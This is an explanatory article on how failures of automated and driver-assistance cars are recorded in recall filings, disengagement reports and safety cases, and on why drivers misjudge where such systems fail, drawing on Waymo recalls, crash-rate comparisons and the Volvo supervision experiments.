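NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses with flashing lights, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The perception system had detected the bus, but an older feature, meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, misbehaved after a software release in August 2025. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and some cars then concluded that they were in the bus's way.

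Other filings explain less. Waymo left the form's field for the cause empty in this filing and in the two on flooded roads and freeway roadworks, although it gave some of the reasons elsewhere. None of the filings includes the number of miles driven or the number of times the cars handled the same situation correctly.

Filings also change. Waymo first reported the roadworks recall on June 12, 2026, and added in the July 2 version that freeway driving had resumed. In the flooding case, NHTSA told Waymo that its report lacked the required description of a remedy and asked for an amended report.

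### Disengagement reports and crash investigations

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test automated vehicles to file a yearly disengagement report. It lists each time the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety, along with the miles driven in automated mode. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counts 23.4 million miles (37.7 million km) in reports covering December 2020 to November 2024.

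These reports include mileage, which the federal ones lack, but only for testing in California. A robotaxi in commercial service has no test driver, so its mistakes don't produce disengagements of this kind. Combining the mileage with other data can also mislead. The same paper divides the number of incidents in a database by the California miles and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. It cautions that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses.

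In 2025, the department proposed replacing the yearly report with more frequent reports on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. Since July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the department. A notice could record that a car entered a closed lane without hitting anything, if an officer saw it happen.

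Crash investigations give the most detail. The NTSB chooses a small number of crashes, collects vehicle data and physical evidence, and publishes a probable cause, which is why the fusion log from Philadelphia is public. But a detailed account of one crash can't show how often the same failure occurs, and the NTSB can only recommend changes. NHTSA looks for patterns across many events in its defect investigations, which can lead to recalls and can begin even when no crash has occurred.

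### Safety arguments made in advance

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed. (A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software.) It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the design or narrow the operational design domain until the remaining risk is acceptable.

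The standard calls a specific circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour a "triggering condition". Low sun behind a road sign could be one. Triggering conditions do harm by exposing a functional insufficiency, such as a camera that loses contrast in glare. A developer can list the triggering conditions it knows about, but can at best estimate how many unknown ones remain, for example from the share of surprises that have occurred only once.

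Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. A top-level claim such as "the car is acceptably safe on freeways" breaks down into narrower claims, each with its own evidence. The standard lists topics the argument must address and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark or minimum mileage. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken on the road to check whether each claim still holds.

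Waymo says it prepares a safety case before it releases a system and uses crash data afterwards to check the process. Neither standard requires developers to publish their work, and US federal rules don't require developers to follow either standard. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a company overlooked a hazard or knew about it and judged the risk acceptable.

### One closed ramp in each record

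Suppose a driverless car misses a closure sign, takes a closed freeway ramp and drives into roadworks at 65 mph (105 km/h), much as Waymo's cars did in Phoenix.

| Record | Who writes it | Entry for the closed ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order report | Company | None if the car hits nothing; a monthly report if it damages a cone |
| Part 573 filing | Company | A line in the list of events, if the company decides that the behaviour is a defect |
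| California disengagement report | Company | None for a car in driverless service; in testing, the date, type of road and cause if the driver took over |
| Crash investigation | NTSB or NHTSA | None without a crash; after one, the car's speed, its sensor data and the layout of the closure |
| ISO 21448 analysis | Developer | The triggering condition (a temporary sign that contradicts the map), the hazardous behaviour and a countermeasure |
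| UL 4600 safety case | Developer | A claim that the car stays out of closed ramps, the evidence for it, and an indicator such as wrong entries per 1,000 closures encountered |

If the car doesn't hit anything, the recall filing may be the only one of these records that the public sees. The indicator in the safety case would be the most useful number, because it counts the closures the car handled correctly as well as its mistakes.

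### Waymo's recalls

Waymo filed two recalls in 2024, after collisions with a towed pickup truck and a utility pole. The table covers five later recalls. The last column gives the number of days from the first event listed to the company's decision to issue a recall.

| Recall | What prompted it | Road speed | Events listed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E-034, chains and gates | Collisions, which NHTSA was investigating | Not given | 16 | 879 |
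| 25E084, school buses | A rise in cars passing stopped buses | Not given; the car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) in the first event | At least 13 | 71 |
| 26E026, flooded roads | One car that drove on after detecting floodwater | 40 mph (64 km/h) limit | 1 | 4 |
| 26E035, freeway roadworks | Cars entering closed ramps and lanes | Freeway; speed not given | 13 | 58 |
| 26E086, closed freeway lanes | More cars entering closed lanes | Freeway; speed not given | 11 | At most 49 |

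The figures for the last recall come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The 49-day count ends at the filing on November 19, 2026, so the decision may have come sooner. Waymo filed a separate recall over police hand signals the same day, and each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

Only the recall over chains and gates lists collisions. Waymo's monitoring of its fleet, police citations and other outside reports therefore revealed failures that crash reports would probably have missed. A company that owns its cars and collects their data has an advantage here, because a carmaker whose customers use a Level 2 system may not learn that a car entered a closed lane.

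Waymo was slower to recognize what a single event meant. It recorded the first school bus event on September 22, 2025, but its engineers didn't identify the cause until October, while analysing a rise in such events. Its safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix ramp closures nine days after the first event, when five more cars had made the same mistake. Fifteen of the 24 freeway events happened on three days, probably because the cars run the same software.

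The number of days is a poor measure of how long people were at risk. In the first two cases, Waymo had updated every car before it decided on a recall, and it restricted driving near possible floods on the day of the event. The count also starts with the first event Waymo listed, which may not have been the first that occurred. Police had issued 12 citations related to the school bus failure, and nobody knows how many similar events they missed. The roadworks filing mentions "other events" without describing them.

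All 11 events in the last recall happened between October 1 and November 9, 2026, after every car had received the June update, so the update didn't solve the problem. Without knowing how many closures the cars encountered, we can't tell whether it made wrong entries less frequent.

### The latest crash rates

Waymo is the only driverless operator whose crash rate outsiders can calculate, because the others don't publish their driverless miles. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (436.6 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, giving more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

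| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's percentages imply 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. They also imply 80 crashes with airbag deployment and 183 with any injury. The intervals in the table come from a Poisson calculation on those counts that treats the human benchmark as exact, so they don't cover errors in the benchmark. One possible source of error is that many crashes go unreported. Waymo corrects for this in the injury comparison but not in the other two, so those two probably understate its advantage.

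The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made a separate comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covered about 50 million driverless miles (80 million km) from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64, which was 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. A similar Poisson calculation gives an interval of about 59% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers' rate, but the sample was small. For crashes with injuries, the overall reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

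Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles (40.7 million km) in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the average driver and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Waymo took part in that research with the insurer Swiss Re. Taken together, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets.

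### The missing freeway miles

Waymo doesn't report freeway miles separately, but says it plans to once it has enough data. It says it has only "limited miles" on freeways, and it leaves freeways out of the human benchmark. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Fox News, and restricted freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026.

Suppose its cars had driven 5 million freeway miles (8 million km) by June without a serious crash. The 3/n bound would still allow a rate as high as 0.6 serious crashes per million miles, almost three times the human benchmark for city streets. The human rate on freeways is probably lower than that, so a convincing comparison would need many more miles.

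The record on city streets is also weak evidence about freeways because the mix of crashes is different. In Waymo's data, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo's cars had 15. Crashes at intersections or with pedestrians or cyclists make up about 63% of the injury crashes its cars avoided, and freeways have few such conflicts. The reduction was smallest, at 48%, for rear-end crashes, which are a major danger on freeways.

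Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or an airbag deployment. Other drivers had often made serious mistakes, and when Waymo's cars were at fault, the usual reason was too much caution. One such car had stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Driving into a closed lane is a different kind of mistake, and it appears in a sample of crashes only if the car hits something.

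### What the average can and can't settle

A good overall crash record can hide a bad freeway record. For example, a hypothetical fleet might drive 95 million miles (153 million km) on city streets and 5 million on freeways. At Waymo's present rate, it would have about one serious crash on the streets, where human drivers would have 20. If it also had one on freeways, where human drivers would have 0.5, it would have 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall but twice as many on freeways. One freeway crash would be too few to show that the freeway difference was more than chance.

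The 24 freeway events in Waymo's two recalls raise a similar problem. If each had a 1% chance of ending in a serious crash, there would be a 79% chance that none did, so the absence of crashes doesn't show that the behaviour was safe. The risk falls heavily on road workers, who have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

But the same events don't refute the average. Suppose each had a 10% chance of ending in a serious crash, close to the highest risk consistent with 24 events and no reported collisions. They would then add 2.4 expected crashes to the three on record. The total would still be 91% below the human benchmark, even counting the 11 events that happened after the period the crash data cover.

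Regulators can accept that a company's overall crash rate is low and still require it to fix a particular failure. The test under federal law is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and a low overall crash rate doesn't cancel out that risk. Before the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided to recall the software.

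## Why people misjudge where these systems fail

Waymo's safety board could draw on records from thousands of cars, but people deciding how far to trust a driver-assistance system usually have only their own trips and the news. From that evidence, they tend to assume that scenes they find easy are also easy for the machine, and that a car that drives smoothly also drives safely. Both assumptions work fairly well for judging human drivers but poorly for judging software.

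### Different scenes, different mistakes

A person who can merge into heavy traffic will almost certainly recognize a fire engine parked across the lane, because both tasks rely on the same eyesight and experience. Driving software can be excellent at merging but poor at recognizing the fire engine. It can also miss an overturned trailer or a stopped car in plain view, which even a child would notice. However, lidar can measure distances in the dark that a person can only guess at.

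These differences make a human supervisor useful, because a driver who missed the same hazards as the software could not correct its mistakes. But drivers who think a scene is easy for the car may not realize they need to step in when the software misses something.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react when a machine fails an easy task. It cites two earlier studies in which people judged a model less accurate after it failed an easy task than after it failed a hard one. In the new experiment, 577 American adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents.

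Raising the number of errors from one to five lowered the average bid from 27 to 21 cents. The type of error made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard tasks, a gap that chance could explain. People may therefore notice that a machine has odd weaknesses without relying on it any less. However, drawing diagrams is very different from driving, and participants risked only small amounts of money.

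### What a smooth drive proves

A half-hour drive at 65 mph (105 km/h) covers 32.5 miles (52 km). By the 3/n rule used earlier, a trouble-free half hour rules out only failure rates above about one per 11 miles (17 km). A trouble-free year of 12,000 miles (19,000 km) rules out rates above one per 4,000 miles (6,400 km), but even one failure per 4,000 miles would be terrible if each failure could cause a serious crash.

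A smooth ride also doesn't show that a car can detect obstacles in time. The car can stay centered in its lane mostly by tracking nearby lines, but to stop for an obstacle at highway speed, it must recognize the obstacle from much farther away. Raising the braking threshold can even make the ride smoother while causing the system to miss more obstacles.

### Volvo's test-track experiments

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied what drivers do when a reliable car meets something it can't handle. The participants were 106 Volvo Cars employees who did not work on automated driving. Each supervised a car on a Swedish test track as it steered itself and followed a lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). After 30 minutes, the lead vehicle swerved to reveal an obstacle, either a soft dummy car or a full garbage bag.

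| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instructions | Brief request to supervise | Two-page manual on the car's limits | Classroom training about a week earlier |
| Reminders | None | Watch the road | Watch the road; for half, also hold the wheel |
| Obstacle | Dummy car | Garbage bag | Either one |
| Car's response | Braked by itself | None | None |
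| Result | 6 drivers steered away | 5 drivers hit it | 16 drivers hit it |

In the two experiments where the car did not brake, 21 of 76 drivers (28%, 95% confidence interval about 19% to 39%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. In the third experiment, nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it.

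*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drivers' reactions in more detail. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it, and then the lead vehicle hid it again. Drivers who trusted the car to handle the obstacle showed surprise at about the same time as those who did not, typically around 7.5 seconds before reaching it. But the trusting drivers typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others.

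All 21 crashes involved drivers in the high-trust group of 46. Of those who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act. One driver who hit the bag said they had been about to steer but held back because they thought the car would. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have affected their answers.

The experiments show that drivers can follow the instructions, watch an obstacle approach and still wait for the car to deal with it. They can't show how often this happens on public roads, because the participants knew they were in a study, had staff in the back seat and met no other traffic. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, perhaps because a garbage bag on a test track seemed harmless.

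Also, no group drove the same course manually, so we don't know how many drivers would have crashed without automation. Pipkorn and colleagues describe another study that made a similar comparison. When the vehicle ahead braked and adaptive cruise control failed without warning, drivers using it braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect their car to slow down by itself.

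Drivers have less time to hesitate at highway speed. The lead vehicle revealed the obstacle when the car was about 60 m (197 ft), or 3 seconds, away from it, and the typical trusting driver began to steer about 1.9 seconds later. At 65 mph, a car would cover 55 m (181 ft) in that time and have 5 m (16 ft) left.

Trust can build quickly on real roads too. After a couple of hours of public-road driving, most participants in *Do you trust me?* did not intervene when the car swerved in response to a suddenly revealed hazard. But not intervening may have been sensible, because the car was already responding. The researchers also inferred trust from this inaction and did not measure it with a questionnaire.

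### Learning where a system fails

A system's error boundary separates the situations it gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a game to test how well people learn one. Players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also reject the advice and have the game compute the answer, which earned nothing. If p is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when

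4p > 16(1 − p), or p > 80%.

Players couldn't judge the objects on their own, so a good score depended on learning when Marvin was wrong. They could learn a simple rule, for example that Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player first concluded that Marvin was wrong only about small red circles, and needed about 45 rounds to learn the actual rule. Scores fell when the rule had two parts or when each object had more features.

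Irregular errors were harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and right about all others, players still improved with practice. When it was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to 50%. Each version had only 25 paid online workers. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless players, so people in general may score lower.

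A Level 2 car's errors resemble those in the hardest version of the game. The car brakes for some stopped vehicles but not others, and occasionally brakes when nothing is there. Ford's speed cutoff for stationary objects is simpler, but a driver who has never heard of it can't easily work it out from experience.

Players also saw the result after every round of the game. A driver who meets one real obstacle in the lane every 10,000 miles (16,000 km), as in the earlier example, would have to drive 450,000 miles (724,000 km) to meet 45. Careful drivers learn even less from each obstacle, because they brake before finding out what the car would have done. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* adds that users of Level 2 systems often have trouble telling which mode the car is in.

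Software updates can make a driver's knowledge of where the system fails obsolete. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that an updated system should remain compatible with what its users have learned to expect. Suppose a driver has learned to take over in ten situations that the software can't handle. An update fixes all ten but introduces failures in three situations where the driver had learned to trust the software. The software now fails in fewer situations, but the driver and car together go from no failures to three.

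### Why drivers relax on freeways

Freeway driving is monotonous, and the system usually handles it. If the driver has to intervene once every 10,000 miles, then at 65 mph they have to supervise for 154 hours between problems. Victor and colleagues cite this as an "irony of automation", meaning that as automation improves, people pay less attention and become less able to take over.

Within half an hour in their first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers had looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at a stretch. At 65 mph, a car travels 232 m (763 ft) in 8 seconds. One driver was asleep when the car reached the dummy. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, also found in simulators that trust rose during an automated drive.

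Drivers who keep watching the road can still lose some of their readiness to steer. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that steering normally links where drivers look to how their hands move, and that automation breaks this link. It cites an experiment in which drivers who took over from automatic steering avoided an obstacle less steadily than those who had been steering all along. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* concludes from a simulator test that drivers are generally unsuited to monitoring a partially automated system if they have to spot its failures unaided.

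Complacency doesn't necessarily cancel out the benefit of better software. Suppose a system needs help once every 10,000 miles and an alert driver fails to respond 5% of the time. That leaves one uncorrected failure every 200,000 miles (322,000 km). If the system becomes ten times as reliable but the driver fails to respond 28% of the time, as on Volvo's track, the distance rises to 357,000 miles (575,000 km), which is less than double.

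### Monitoring the driver

Reminders can keep drivers' eyes on the road. In Victor and colleagues' second experiment, drivers got reminders and none looked away for more than 8 seconds, but nearly a third still hit the bag. A camera that tracks where a driver is looking can't detect whether the driver expects the car to brake.

Driver-monitoring cameras can also fail to see the driver's eyes. According to Digital Trends, Tesla's owner's manual says that the monitoring does not activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when a hat or sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h (62 mph) on a Canadian highway. Some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic dolls' heads. These cases show that drivers can get past the monitoring, but they don't show how many do.

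Tesla's release notes for version 15 of Full Self-Driving, which Teslarati published in November 2026, list two changes to driver monitoring. It now works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, which should close one of these gaps. But it is also less strict in "higher speed driver profiles", the settings for people who want the car to drive faster. The notes don't specify how much less strict it is or include any evidence that the change is safe.

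Higher speed is a reason to make driver monitoring stricter. The second Volvo experiment limited a single glance away from the road to 3.4 seconds. A car covers 99 m (324 ft) in that time at 65 mph and 114 m (374 ft) at 75 mph (121 km/h). The limit at 75 mph would have to fall to 2.9 seconds to keep the distance at 99 m.

Tesla may still have had a reason to relax the rules, because unnecessary alerts annoy attentive drivers and may encourage some of them to defeat the system. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which draws on interviews with Tesla users, reports that some complained the car told them to hold the wheel when they already were. Reducing false alerts at every speed would address that complaint better.

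### The opposite mistake

People can also give a strange failure too much weight. One of the Tesla users said that phantom braking on an Interstate had slowed the car from 80 to about 40 mph (129 to 64 km/h) almost instantly, and that they did not use the system for about a month afterward. That is an understandable response to a dangerous error, but Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people abandoned simple algorithms after small mistakes they would have forgiven in a human adviser. In other studies they cite, people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's.

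Surveys suggest that Americans are often most wary of the driving systems that need the least human supervision. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, about six in ten US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13% said they would trust one. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise and 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, though both are Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise at all times. Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets.

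Human failures in difficult scenes attract less attention because they are familiar. Fog-related crashes in the US averaged about 25,000 a year from 2007 to 2016 and killed more than 400 people a year, according to the Federal Highway Administration. About 900 people died in US work-zone crashes in 2023. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking at 65 mph needs 149 m (489 ft) to stop on a wet road, which leaves almost no margin when fog limits visibility to 150 m (492 ft). Glare and darkness also impair drivers' vision, and roadworks confuse them.

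These totals don't show whether people or machines do better. A fair comparison would count failures per encounter with the same kind of scene, and few records of human driving include the scenes that people handled correctly. Human drivers also set a high standard overall. Victor and colleagues cite Swedish figures of one crash with a severe or fatal injury per 126 million km (78 million miles) on motorways, compared with one per 39 million km (24 million miles) on all roads. For a Level 2 system, the relevant comparison is between the same person driving with and without it.

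### Names, training and displays

Digital Trends reports that Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and that Tesla offered to use "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Names affect what people believe. In a 2019 IIHS survey, 48% of drivers asked about a system called "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of four other names. The survey did not test whether a different name changes how people drive. A new name may also have little effect if the company's other messages contradict it. When someone asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using Full Self-Driving, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

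Training has a mixed record. In the Volvo experiments, five of the 16 drivers who read the two-page manual hit the garbage bag. After classroom training, four of 15 did so under similar conditions, a difference too small to show a benefit. Direct experience did not solve the problem either. The drivers in the second experiment had already seen the car drift out of its lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag.

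Casner (2019) says in *What Do We Tell Drivers* that a list of a system's limits is a necessary first step but is not enough. Research on airline cockpits since the late 1970s has found that even pilots were sometimes surprised by their automation and could not predict what it would do next.

Training may work better when drivers can see a failure coming. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, taught 16 drivers to identify predictable failures. The drivers put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner at those failures than at unpredictable ones. Because everyone had the training, the study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the visible cues. It also offers little help with a stopped car that the system handles one day and misses the next.

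A display of what the car detects could in principle show the driver that the car has missed a hazard before reaching it. Version 15 of Full Self-Driving includes a live picture of the surroundings and the car's planned path, but Tesla's release notes report no test of whether it helps drivers intervene. At 65 mph, a driver who looks at the screen for one second travels 29 m (95 ft) without watching the road. A realistic picture could also reassure drivers too much, since a car can display an obstacle correctly and still fail to brake for it.

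Victor and colleagues conclude that carmakers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead and share control. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would probably steer more often and trust the car less if it kept to its lane less precisely. They did not test this, and carmakers may hesitate to try it because buyers tend to see precise steering as a sign of quality.
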